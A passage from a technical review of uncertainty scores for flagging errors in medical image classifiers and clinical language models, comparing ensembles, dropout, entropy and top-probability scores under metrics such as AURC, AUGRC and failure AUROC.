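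*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. It proposes starting from the decision to be made and defining uncertainty as the smallest expected loss that any available action can achieve. With logarithmic loss this is entropy, and with squared error it is variance. If all mistakes carry the same loss, it is 1 minus the top probability, the quantity in Chow's rule. On this view, total uncertainty determines whether to answer or refer the case, and the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters only for deciding what data to gather.

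The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after seeing more data, so it depends on which data one would collect. Mutual information is only an estimate of it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* tests this estimate on simple models where the true value can be computed, and finds large errors when data are scarce. It also cites earlier experiments in which treating all of the predictive entropy as reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information. Mutual information was still better than predictive entropy for choosing examples to label. The proposed explanation is that it tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters when labels are chosen one batch at a time.

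*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part that more training data would remove. The proof uses two settings. All training cases come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. In the second, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model's prediction in the second setting has 1 bit of uncertainty, and all of it is mutual information because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. More cases from the first setting would never reduce this uncertainty, but one label from the second would remove it.

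One could answer that uncertainty is "reducible" if some data, from any source, would reduce it. Young accepts this but points out that it changes the definition, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on where the data comes from. This matters to a hospital that has bought a new camera, since thousands more photographs from the old camera may not reduce the uncertainty about the new one, while a small labelled sample from the new camera could remove most of it.

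The mutual information in the example is that of an ideal reasoner, and according to Young's other result, an ensemble of real networks need not reproduce it. If training drives every network to the same predictions, their disagreement shrinks to zero even when the ideal reasoner would remain uncertain. If the networks instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, then under Young's simplifying assumptions their variance comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chooses. Young reports experiments that agree with both results. The paper is a single-author preprint, and ordinary classifiers match neither case exactly, but the second is close to how engineers train a deep ensemble. Before using mutual information as a warning, a hospital would need to check on labelled cases from its own patients that the networks disagree more when they are wrong.

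## Does averaging find errors that one network misses?

An ensemble can reduce the number of mistakes that reach patients by making fewer mistakes, or by giving its mistakes lower confidence scores so that more of them go to a clinician. Averaging usually reduces the number of mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives the remaining mistakes lower confidence scores, partly because they measure this effect differently.

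### Why the metric decides the answer

Bernhardt and colleagues reject risk-coverage curves for comparing confidence scores, because an ensemble's higher accuracy alone can lower its curve. They instead use failure AUROC and the share of errors that the system misses when it refers 20% of its correct predictions.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC. A wrong answer that nobody flags does the same harm to a patient whether a better classifier or a better score would have prevented it. The choice of score also tends to change the classifier, because a system that scores cases by averaged probabilities normally takes its answers from those probabilities too.

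Failure AUROC can fall when a classifier improves. Suppose a network classifies ten photographs and gets two wrong, which rank fifth and tenth when ordered from most to least confident. Its failure AUROC is 0.75. If an ensemble corrects the tenth answer and leaves everything else unchanged, failure AUROC drops to 0.44, because the ensemble has removed the error that was easiest to flag. Yet the clinic is no worse off at any threshold, and it is better off when it refers nobody.

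Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, share Jaeger's aim (he is one of them) but object to the arithmetic of AURC. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% with one case retained, 50% with two and 33% with three, so a single confident mistake can dominate the average. They divide the errors by the number of all cases, $N$, instead of by the number retained:

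$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{\text{errors that the system does not flag}}{N}$$

The area under this curve is the AUGRC, and lower is better. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and failure AUROC $A$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

AUGRC is half the chance that, for two cases drawn at random, the more confident answer is wrong. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the whole chance, but their formula gives half.) Raising either accuracy or failure AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, but doesn't always lower AURC.

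The three metrics can give different verdicts on the same ten photographs:

| System | Confidence ranks of its wrong answers | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 6, 7, 8 | 0.714 | 0.146 | 0.105 |
| Ensemble A | 5, 8 | 0.625 | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| Ensemble B | 2, 10 | 0.563 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

The single network beats both ensembles on failure AUROC but loses to both on AUGRC. On AURC, it loses to ensemble A but beats ensemble B, because ensemble B's one very confident mistake outweighs its higher accuracy.

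Traub and colleagues found a real case of this with small photographs in ten classes. They compared the predictive entropy of Monte Carlo dropout with a score from a network that had learned to abstain during training. The abstaining network was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse because of a handful of its 446 mistakes. It made these few very confidently, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six datasets and 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the datasets.

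AURC gives extra weight to confident mistakes because it includes coverages of a few percent, where the system refers nearly every patient. Few clinics would buy such a system, which weakens the case for the extra weight, even though clinicians are least likely to catch confident mistakes.

AUGRC seems the better metric for choosing between two complete systems. Because it mixes detection with accuracy, it can't show whether averaging improves error detection. Failure AUROC comes closer to measuring detection alone, but it scores each system on a different set of mistakes.

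### The 2022 benchmark on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including the top probability of one network, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three networks. They trained each network five times from different random starts and combined different sets of three of the trained copies into five ensembles. An ensemble's confidence score was the average of its three networks' probabilities for the class the ensemble predicted.

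They also fixed a flaw in earlier comparisons, which had tested dropout on a network trained with it but taken the baseline from a network trained without it. They trained every network with dropout and left it on after training only for the dropout method.

| Dataset | Task | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Organs in CT scans, 11 classes | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
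| PathMNIST | Colon tissue, 9 classes | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells, 8 classes | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound, 3 classes | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| RSNA | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| EyePACS | Diabetic retinopathy | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The figures are accuracies for the first four datasets and areas under the ROC curve for the last two. The ensemble scored higher than the single network on all six, though barely on breast ultrasound, while dropout made almost no difference.

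No method, including ensembles, consistently detected errors better than the single network's top probability. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs for most of the methods, including ensembles, and got the same result. Failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores were useful, but on most datasets they missed a large share of errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

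The choice of metric matters on OrganAMNIST because the ensemble is more accurate than the single network. If both had a failure AUROC of 0.85, the ensemble's AUGRC would be 0.0140 and the single network's 0.0181, a 22% reduction due only to the ensemble making fewer mistakes. The ensemble's failure AUROC would have to fall to about 0.79 for the two AUGRCs to be equal. An AURC or AUGRC table would therefore have clearly favored averaging on this dataset even if the ensemble's score were somewhat worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions.

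The lack of a consistent improvement doesn't rule out a small benefit, which the benchmark had limited power to detect. The breast ultrasound collection has 780 images, of which a fifth were for testing. At an accuracy of 0.74, that leaves about 40 errors, so moving a single error from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the failure AUROC by about 0.025. The five ensembles also weren't independent trials, because any two sets of three drawn from five networks share at least one member. Each ensemble had three members, fewer than the five that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend.

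### Retinal photographs in 2026

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues assembled over 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 public datasets. They tested for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) and age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which affects the centre of the retina. Each test classified photographs as healthy or diseased.

The study used three models. The first had learned its features from everyday photographs, and the second from 1.6 million unlabelled retinal photographs. The third was a version of the first trained with focal loss, which puts more weight on difficult examples and is supposed to improve calibration. For each model, the study compared one network's top probability with several scores from an ensemble of five networks, and with the standard deviation of its predictions over 20 altered views of the photograph.

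| Model and disease | Top probability, one network | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation among members | Mutual information | Standard deviation over altered views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, AMD | 0.126 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.052 |
| General, retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.216 | 0.184 |
| General, glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.106 | 0.132 | 0.042 |
| Retinal, AMD | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
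| Retinal, retinopathy | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.194 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| Retinal, glaucoma | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.053 |
| Focal loss, AMD | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.132 |
| Focal loss, retinopathy | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.116 |

All figures are AURC, so lower is better. Disagreement, scored as the standard deviation among members, did worse than one network's top probability in all nine rows, and the confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero. Mutual information, another measure of disagreement, did worse still.

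The entropy of the average is a fairer test of averaging. With two classes, it ranks cases exactly as the averaged top probability does, so its column differs from the first only in using five networks instead of one. It was better than the first column in one row, equal in one and worse in seven, never by more than 0.016. Averaging made little difference on these photographs.

But the members of these ensembles hardly differed. Jebeli and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only a linear output layer, five times, with different random starts and different divisions of the data. Training a linear layer on fixed features is essentially logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima, so the five members should end up nearly alike apart from the effects of the different data and early stopping. The results agree: expected member entropy, which leaves out disagreement, had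 the same AURC to three decimals as the entropy of the average in all nine rows, so disagreement had almost no effect on the ranking. The benchmark is good evidence against ensembles of output layers but little evidence about ensembles of full networks, whose members can reach different solutions.

Altering the photograph gave the largest gains and some of the largest losses. With the general model, it cut AURC for glaucoma from 0.078 to 0.042, and the clinic could keep 61% of cases instead of 44% while holding the error rate among kept cases to at most 5%. For AMD, the share it could keep rose from 5% to 57%. For retinopathy, the method made things worse, and no score let the clinic keep more than 6% of cases at that error rate.

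Calibration may explain the pattern. In the four rows where altered views beat the top probability, averaging over them also lowered the expected calibration error by at least 0.04. In the five rows where they did worse, that error changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. Jebeli and colleagues weighted training so that rare diseased photographs counted as much as common healthy ones, which tends to push the probability of disease too high. The general model's calibration error for AMD was 0.257. Probabilities that far off can lead a system to send the wrong photographs to the clinician, as Leibig and colleagues suspected of their own network, and to classify many healthy eyes as diseased. Averaging over altered views may have helped mainly by lowering those probabilities.

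The retinal model's results for AMD fit this explanation. Its ability to separate diseased from healthy eyes fell from 0.883 to 0.810 with altered views, yet its AURC more than halved. A clinic could probably get much of the same improvement by recalibrating one network on labelled cases. The benchmark set aside a fifth of the test photographs for calibration, but it used them for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes, rather than to correct the single network's probabilities before comparing scores.

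Results for altered views were less encouraging on chest X-rays. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared them with the network's margin, which measures how far its output is from the point where the answer would change. For DenseNet-121, the margin had the higher failure AUROC in five of six comparisons across three collections of X-rays, in one case by 0.842 to 0.719. Combining the two scores raised failure AUROC by at most 0.018 over the margin alone and lowered it once. Both scores ranked the same set of decisions, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

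### Ensembles of fully trained networks

A few recent medical studies have trained every layer of every ensemble member. Of these, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) comes closest to isolating error detection. It compared one network with an ensemble of three that differed in their random starts, using 271 brain tumour scans that none of them had trained on. The networks label every point in a scan, and the study used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated correctly labelled points from wrong ones. The single network scored around 0.87, and the ensemble raised this by 0.004 to 0.009, depending on the region of the tumour. The improvement was statistically significant but small. If each correctly labelled point is paired with a wrong one, the ensemble gave the correct point higher confidence in at most nine more pairs per thousand. The ensemble's labels were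 also slightly more accurate, so part of the gain may come from a change in which points it got wrong.

*Lost in the Folds* (2026) avoids the difference in accuracy, but it compares two kinds of ensemble rather than an ensemble with one network. In one kind, the members trained on the same data from different random starts. In the other, each member trained on a different portion of the data, as in cross-validation. Both kinds outlined organs and other structures about equally well, but the ensembles whose members differed only in their random starts had the lower AURC. How the members come to differ can therefore affect flagging even when accuracy stays the same. Jebeli and colleagues gave their output layers different portions of the data as well as different starts, which may have been a further disadvantage.

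For classification, the most encouraging figures come from single cells in cervical smears. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) averaged two networks of different designs. Accuracy rose from 98.24% to 98.46%, which means about an eighth fewer mistakes, and AURC fell by 43%, from 0.0028 to 0.0016. If the remaining mistakes had kept the same average positions in the ranking, AURC would also have fallen by only about an eighth, so most of the reduction must come from the order of the cases.

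There were so few mistakes that moving a handful of confident ones down the confidence ranking could produce a fall in AURC of this size, a weakness of the metric that Traub and colleagues identified. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Albzour and Lam also picked the two networks from nine candidates using the same data they then tested the pair on. They report that the same two designs halved AURC on a second collection of smears in a companion study, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A larger test with failure AUROC would be more convincing.

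Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, fine-tuned every layer of nine networks on chest X-rays. The ensemble separated diseased from healthy patients slightly better than its best member, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.8559 against 0.8514. They had chosen the nine from 14 networks based partly on test-set results, which may explain some of the difference. They calculated the ensemble's predictive entropy and mutual information and recommend using them to decide which cases an expert should review, but the metrics they list measure diagnosis and calibration, not whether the uncertain cases were the wrong ones.

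Outside medicine, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles of four networks did best on AURC and AUGRC when labelling the pixels of street scenes. The ensembles were also among the most accurate, so this result is confounded in the way Bernhardt and colleagues warned about.

These studies suggest that full ensembles rank errors slightly better than one network. The gain with the strongest statistical support is under 0.01 in AUROC and comes from segmentation. Bernhardt and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

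### Asking a language model the same question repeatedly

A large language model acts as a classifier when a doctor gives it a case and a list of possible diagnoses. It generates words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. One can ask the question 20 times, take the most common answer and compute the entropy of the answers. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, since one set of weights produces every answer.

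Whether asking a model the same question repeatedly counts as averaging depends on how the model responds. If it replies with a single letter straight away, the share of replies that say A only estimates the probability the model computed for A the first time. With twenty replies, that estimate has a standard error of up to 0.11, so repetition adds noise and expense if the provider already reveals the probability. If the model writes out its reasoning first, each reply can follow a different line of argument, and the votes average over arguments that a single reply leaves out.

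In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 94 multiple-choice cases. They asked each question 20 times and had the model state its confidence as a percentage with every answer.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | Accuracy, majority of 20 | Failure AUROC, first stated confidence | Failure AUROC, entropy of 20 votes |
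|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 74.5% | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.755 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 48.9% | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.576 |

Voting changed accuracy significantly only for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which gained six correct answers. For that model, the entropy of the votes was no better at finding the remaining errors than the confidence it stated the first time. Voting didn't improve Gemini-3-Pro's answers, but the entropy of the votes flagged its errors far better than its stated confidence, which was close to useless. A score that multiplied the share of votes by the average stated confidence did best for three of the four models, reaching 0.826 with Gemini-3-Pro. With only 94 cases, most confidence intervals extend about 0.1 in each direction, so only Gemini-3-Pro shows a clear difference between the last two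 columns. Han and colleagues didn't test the probabilities that the models assign to their answers, which would be the closest equivalent of a single network's top probability.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is least useful for finding errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and scored confidence by the entropy of repeated answers, scaled so that 100% means the model always gave the same one. Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Of all answers, 12.0% were these high-risk errors, and 8.0% were high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence. Accepting every answer with at least 80% confidence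 would therefore have let through about two thirds of the high-risk errors.

Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Wind and colleagues also combined models in threes, and on 5.9% of the questions all three chose the same wrong option.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem outside medicine. Three further answers all agreed with the original wrong answer in four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. Agreement was the weakest signal in the study, with a failure AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. Asking the model afterwards how likely its answer was to be true gave 0.920 and 0.959, respectively. All four figures are rough because there were so few errors.

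*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models found little connection between consistency and accuracy when ChatGPT-4 diagnosed cases from the United States medical licensing exam. For four of the five prompts tested, correct diagnoses were not significantly more repeatable than wrong ones. Its measure of consistency compares tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, so it may partly reflect changes in wording that leave the diagnosis the same.

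### An experiment that would settle the question

Most of these comparisons change the answers and the scores together. A cleaner experiment would keep the answers fixed. Researchers would take one network's diagnoses for a set of photographs and rank them twice, once by that network's own probability for each diagnosis and once by the average probability that five other networks give it. Both rankings would contain the same mistakes, so accuracy would be equal. By Traub and colleagues' formula, the ranking with the higher failure AUROC would then also have the lower AUGRC, and the main dispute about metrics would not arise. The chest X-ray comparison of altered views with the margin did keep the answers fixed, but it didn't include an ensemble.

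The ensemble's members would need to be complete networks trained from different random starts, and the researchers should recalibrate the single network and the ensemble on the same labelled cases before comparing them. They should also rank the diagnoses by the probabilities of one larger network that is as accurate as the ensemble, since Abe and colleagues argue that such a network offers the same benefits. If the larger network found as many mistakes as the ensemble, the ensemble's gain would come from better probabilities in general, not from averaging.

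The test set has to be large. If the true gain in failure AUROC is about 0.01, a set with 40 errors is too small to reveal it, because one misplaced error can shift the result by more than 0.02. The retinal collection that Bernhardt and colleagues used has 42,670 test photographs and should yield thousands of errors. Training five ensembles with no members in common would show whether the result depends on which networks are in the ensemble. This would require 25 training runs on each dataset, plus the runs for the single networks and the larger network.

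## Which summary of the averaged probabilities finds errors best?

A clinic that averages several networks' probabilities still has to choose a score for ranking cases for referral. It can use the top probability or the entropy of the averaged distribution, or it can measure how much the networks disagree. All of these scores can rank the same set of answers, so comparing them avoids the main difficulty in comparing an ensemble with a single network, which is that accuracy changes along with the score.

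### Two classes give one ranking

Let $q$ be the top probability of a two-class distribution. It lies between 0.5 and 1, and the other class has probability $1-q$. The entropy and its slope (in natural logarithms) are:

$$H(q) = -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dH}{dq} = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For every $q$ above 0.5, the fraction $(1-q)/q$ is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and entropy falls as $q$ rises. One case therefore has higher entropy than another exactly when it has a lower top probability. Every threshold on one score flags the same cases as some threshold on the other. For example, referring cases with a top probability below 0.9 is the same as referring those with an entropy above 0.469 bits. The two scores therefore have the same AURC and failure AUROC.

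The uncertainty measure Abe and colleagues used, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, equals $2q(1-q)$ with two classes and also falls as $q$ rises, so it gives the same ranking. Mutual information and expected member entropy can give different rankings because they depend on the individual members as well as the average.

This result can help check published comparisons. If a study of a two-class diagnosis reports that entropy finds errors better than top probability does on the same averaged distribution, the difference must come from rounding, the handling of ties or a mistake.

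### Three or more classes

With three classes, the two scores can disagree:

| Averaged distribution | Chance that the answer is wrong | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.37 |

If the probabilities are correct and a clinic can refer only one of these patients, it should refer the first. Entropy is higher for the second because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which doesn't affect the chance that the prediction is wrong.

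The scores have less room to disagree when the network is confident. For a top probability $q$ of at least 0.5 and $K$ classes, entropy is lowest when one rival class holds all the remaining probability and highest when the rivals share it equally:

$$H(q) \;\leq\; \text{entropy} \;\leq\; H(q) + (1-q)\log(K-1)$$

With three classes and a top probability of 0.95, entropy can range only from 0.29 to 0.34 bits. With 100 classes, it can reach 0.62 bits, about the same as a split of 0.85 and 0.15 between two classes. An answer with a 5% chance of error would then have nearly the same entropy as one with a 15% chance.

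The scores differ because entropy is the expected logarithmic loss, whereas 1 minus the top probability is the expected loss when all mistakes count equally. Entropy is therefore the right score when predictions are judged by logarithmic loss, but a clinic usually cares about wrong answers. Entropy could still find more errors in practice if the probabilities are inaccurate and their spread among the less likely classes is related to how they are inaccurate, which only experiments can show.

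### The trap in moving the cut-off

The two-class result assumes that the system answers with the more probable class, but a clinic that worries more about missed disease than false alarms may want a lower cut-off. For instance, if a missed disease is four times as harmful as a false alarm, reporting disease whenever its probability exceeds 0.2 minimises the expected harm.

| Probability of disease | Answer at a cut-off of 0.2 | Chance that the answer is wrong | Entropy in bits | Expected cost of the answer |
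|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Healthy | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | Diseased | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | Diseased | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | Diseased | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | Diseased | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The patient at 0.25 has a 75% chance of a wrong answer, compared with 50% for the patient at 0.50. Entropy is lower for the first patient, so a clinic that ranks by entropy would refer the two in the wrong order. Top probability also gives the wrong order, because it is 0.75 for the first patient and 0.50 for the second. The probability of the predicted class, which Bernhardt and colleagues used, gives the right order because it is 0.25 for the first patient and 0.50 for the second.

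Another remedy is to score each prediction by the distance between its probability and the cut-off. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) define this margin score in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* and note that it is equivalent to entropy when the cut-off is 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.2, the score correctly ranks patients near 0.2 as the most doubtful. But it gives patients at 0.10 and 0.30 the same score, although the expected costs of their predictions are 0.40 and 0.70. If the clinic can state its costs, expected cost is the better score.

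### FD-Shifts

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues published FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compared confidence scores from four research fields, each of which had been testing its methods separately. It covered six image collections:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small everyday photographs in 10 and 100 classes
- SVHN, photographs of house numbers
- iWildCam, photographs of wild animals
- BREEDS, photographs from ImageNet in broad classes
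- CAMELYON, images of tissue with or without a tumour

The models trained for the benchmark were small convolutional networks and a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The benchmark averaged probabilities over 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. It didn't include deep ensembles, so it compares only ways of summarising a dropout average.

The table gives AURC times 1,000 for the convolutional networks, and lower is better. The four scores in each row rank the answers from the same dropout average. In the shifted tests, corruption means artificial noise, blur and similar damage. Sub-class shift means unfamiliar varieties or sources of familiar classes. New classes are ones the network doesn't know, so it has no right answer to choose.

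| Test images | Top probability | Predictive entropy | Expected member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 4.91 |
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.89 | 7.94 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100, corruption | 269 | 273 | 274 | 282 |
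| CIFAR-10, corruption | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 88.2 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 65.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| iWildCam, new classes | 180 | 175 | 175 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 318 | 306 | 308 | 302 |

On CAMELYON, which has two classes, top probability and entropy tied, as the proof implies. On the other five unshifted image datasets, top probability did best. It beat entropy by about 8% on CIFAR-100 and by 1% to 4% on the other four. The results table has no error bars, and most figures are averages of five runs, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

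The lead on CIFAR-100 nearly disappeared with the vision transformer, which scored 13.7 with top probability and 13.8 with entropy. The transformer was much more accurate, at about 92% compared with 73% for the convolutional network in a separate test without dropout. More confident predictions would explain the small gap, since they leave less room for entropy to differ from top probability.

Far more errors went undetected under shift, whichever score was used. On CIFAR-100, corruption quadrupled the AURC of top probability. The scores differed little from each other on corrupted images and under sub-class shift, but entropy did slightly better on some new classes. Entropy may therefore be worth testing if a clinic is mainly worried about inputs that belong to no known class, although the gain in the table is at most 4%.

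Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also did well only in narrow cases. When a transformer trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis score, which is based on an image's distance from the training classes, beat top probability with 48.8 against 52.7 (lower is better). On unshifted BREEDS photographs it did worse than top probability, with 4.71 against 1.89. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat top probability across a realistic range of failures.

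If expected member entropy measures noise and mutual information measures lack of knowledge, expected member entropy should find errors better on ordinary images and mutual information should do better on unfamiliar ones. In the benchmark, expected member entropy did beat mutual information on five of the six ordinary collections, but mutual information was not better on shifted images as a group. It did better for CIFAR-100 networks shown images from TinyImageNet, and much worse for iWildCam networks shown new classes. The benchmark therefore doesn't support choosing between the two measures by the kind of failure a clinic expects.

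These results are several years old, and the ranking of methods with similar scores may depend on the metric. Traub and colleagues found in 2024 that the ranking changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC.

### When probabilities round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can damage the ranking of predictions by top probability. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 0.99999994. With two classes, a lead of 18 between the logits is enough to make the larger probability round to exactly 1, so a prediction with a lead of 18 ties with one that has a lead of 30. In 64-bit arithmetic, the probability doesn't round to 1 until the lead reaches about 38.

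Rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The failure AUROC of its top probability was 0.86 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit, and its AURC was more than three times as high in 32-bit. On BREEDS, the failure AUROC was 0.89 in 32-bit and 0.94 in 64-bit. The convolutional networks had smaller logits, so 32-bit arithmetic barely affected them. However, storing their logits in 16 bits to save disk space made their rankings worse.

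Rounding should affect entropy less than the top probability, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. When the top probability has rounded to 1, the other classes may still have stored probabilities of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-12}$, so predictions can still differ in entropy. Entropy can therefore do better in a 32-bit comparison because of rounding alone, even with two classes. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before applying softmax. Another option is to rank by the sum of the other classes' probabilities, which equals 1 minus the top probability but is less likely to round to a tie.

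### Five grades of retinopathy

Most earlier tests of entropy on retinal photographs used two classes and public datasets. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022) added 56,419 photographs from the routine work of a Finnish hospital district and tested both the two-class task and the full scale from grade 0 to 4. They trained ten models, including a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and referred the 30% or 50% of photographs with the highest entropy.

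With two classes, referral by entropy also helped on the hospital's photographs. Of the ten models trained and tested on them, eight separated diseased from healthy eyes better once half the photographs were referred. The deep ensemble's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.974 to 0.981.

For five grades, Jaskari and colleagues measured agreement with the doctors' grades by the quadratic weighted kappa:

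$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, C_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the number of photographs with predicted grade $i$ and true grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance if the predictions had the same totals but were unrelated to the true grades. Mistaking grade 4 for grade 0 counts 16 times as much as missing by one grade. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

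Referral by entropy lowered kappa for nine of the ten models trained and tested at the hospital, which the researchers call extremely concerning. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between score and goal, since entropy ignores the distance between grades. A prediction split evenly between grades 0 and 1 has the same entropy as one split evenly between grades 0 and 4, but the second could lead to a much worse mistake. Top probability, which the study didn't test, also ignores this distance.

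However, the fall in kappa doesn't prove that entropy kept more mistakes, because kappa also depends on which grades remain. Suppose a network reads photographs of 60 healthy eyes and 40 diseased ones and gets five of each wrong. Its accuracy is 90% and kappa is 0.79. A clinic then refers half of the photographs, leaving 47 healthy eyes and 3 diseased ones, with one mistake of each kind. Accuracy rises to 96%, but kappa falls to 0.65, because guessing "healthy" would now be right nearly every time. Something similar could have happened at the hospital, where 90% of the test photographs had grade 0 or 1 and only 24 had grade 4. The error rate for the photographs each model kept would show whether entropy kept more mistakes, but the published tables report only kappa.

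Jaskari and colleagues designed a score, QWK-Risk, to suit kappa. They start with a validation set's confusion matrix, which counts the cases for each pair of predicted and true grades. For a new photograph, they add one case to the matrix and recompute kappa, repeating this separately for each possible pair. They then average the results, weighted by the model's probabilities for both grades. A low expected kappa means the photograph should go to a doctor. The table shows kappa times 100 for the deep ensemble. EyePACS is the collection from the public competition, Messidor-2 comes from France, and APTOS comes from India.

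| Training photographs | Test photographs | None referred | Entropy, 30% referred | Entropy, 50% referred | QWK-Risk, 30% referred | QWK-Risk, 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish hospital | Finnish hospital | 81.1 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| EyePACS | EyePACS | 81.3 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| EyePACS | Messidor-2 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| EyePACS | APTOS | 85.4 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

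QWK-Risk reversed the decline at the hospital but did badly on APTOS, where entropy worked well. QWK-Risk depends on the validation table, and the mix of grades in APTOS, which comes from India, was very different from the mix in the validation data.

With the Finnish hospital's mix of grades and a kappa of 0.8, QWK-Risk also gives a lower uncertainty score to an eye whose probability is split evenly between grades 3 and 4 than to an eye that is certainly healthy. Advanced cases are so rare there that adding one greatly increases the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa even if the grade is off by one. A clinic using QWK-Risk could therefore send clearly healthy eyes to a doctor while accepting doubtful grades for advanced disease. Ranking photographs by the expected squared error of the best available grade would account for the distance between grades without this problem.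 This is the general version of Chow's rule with $(i-j)^2$ as the loss.

### The members' mean against their spread

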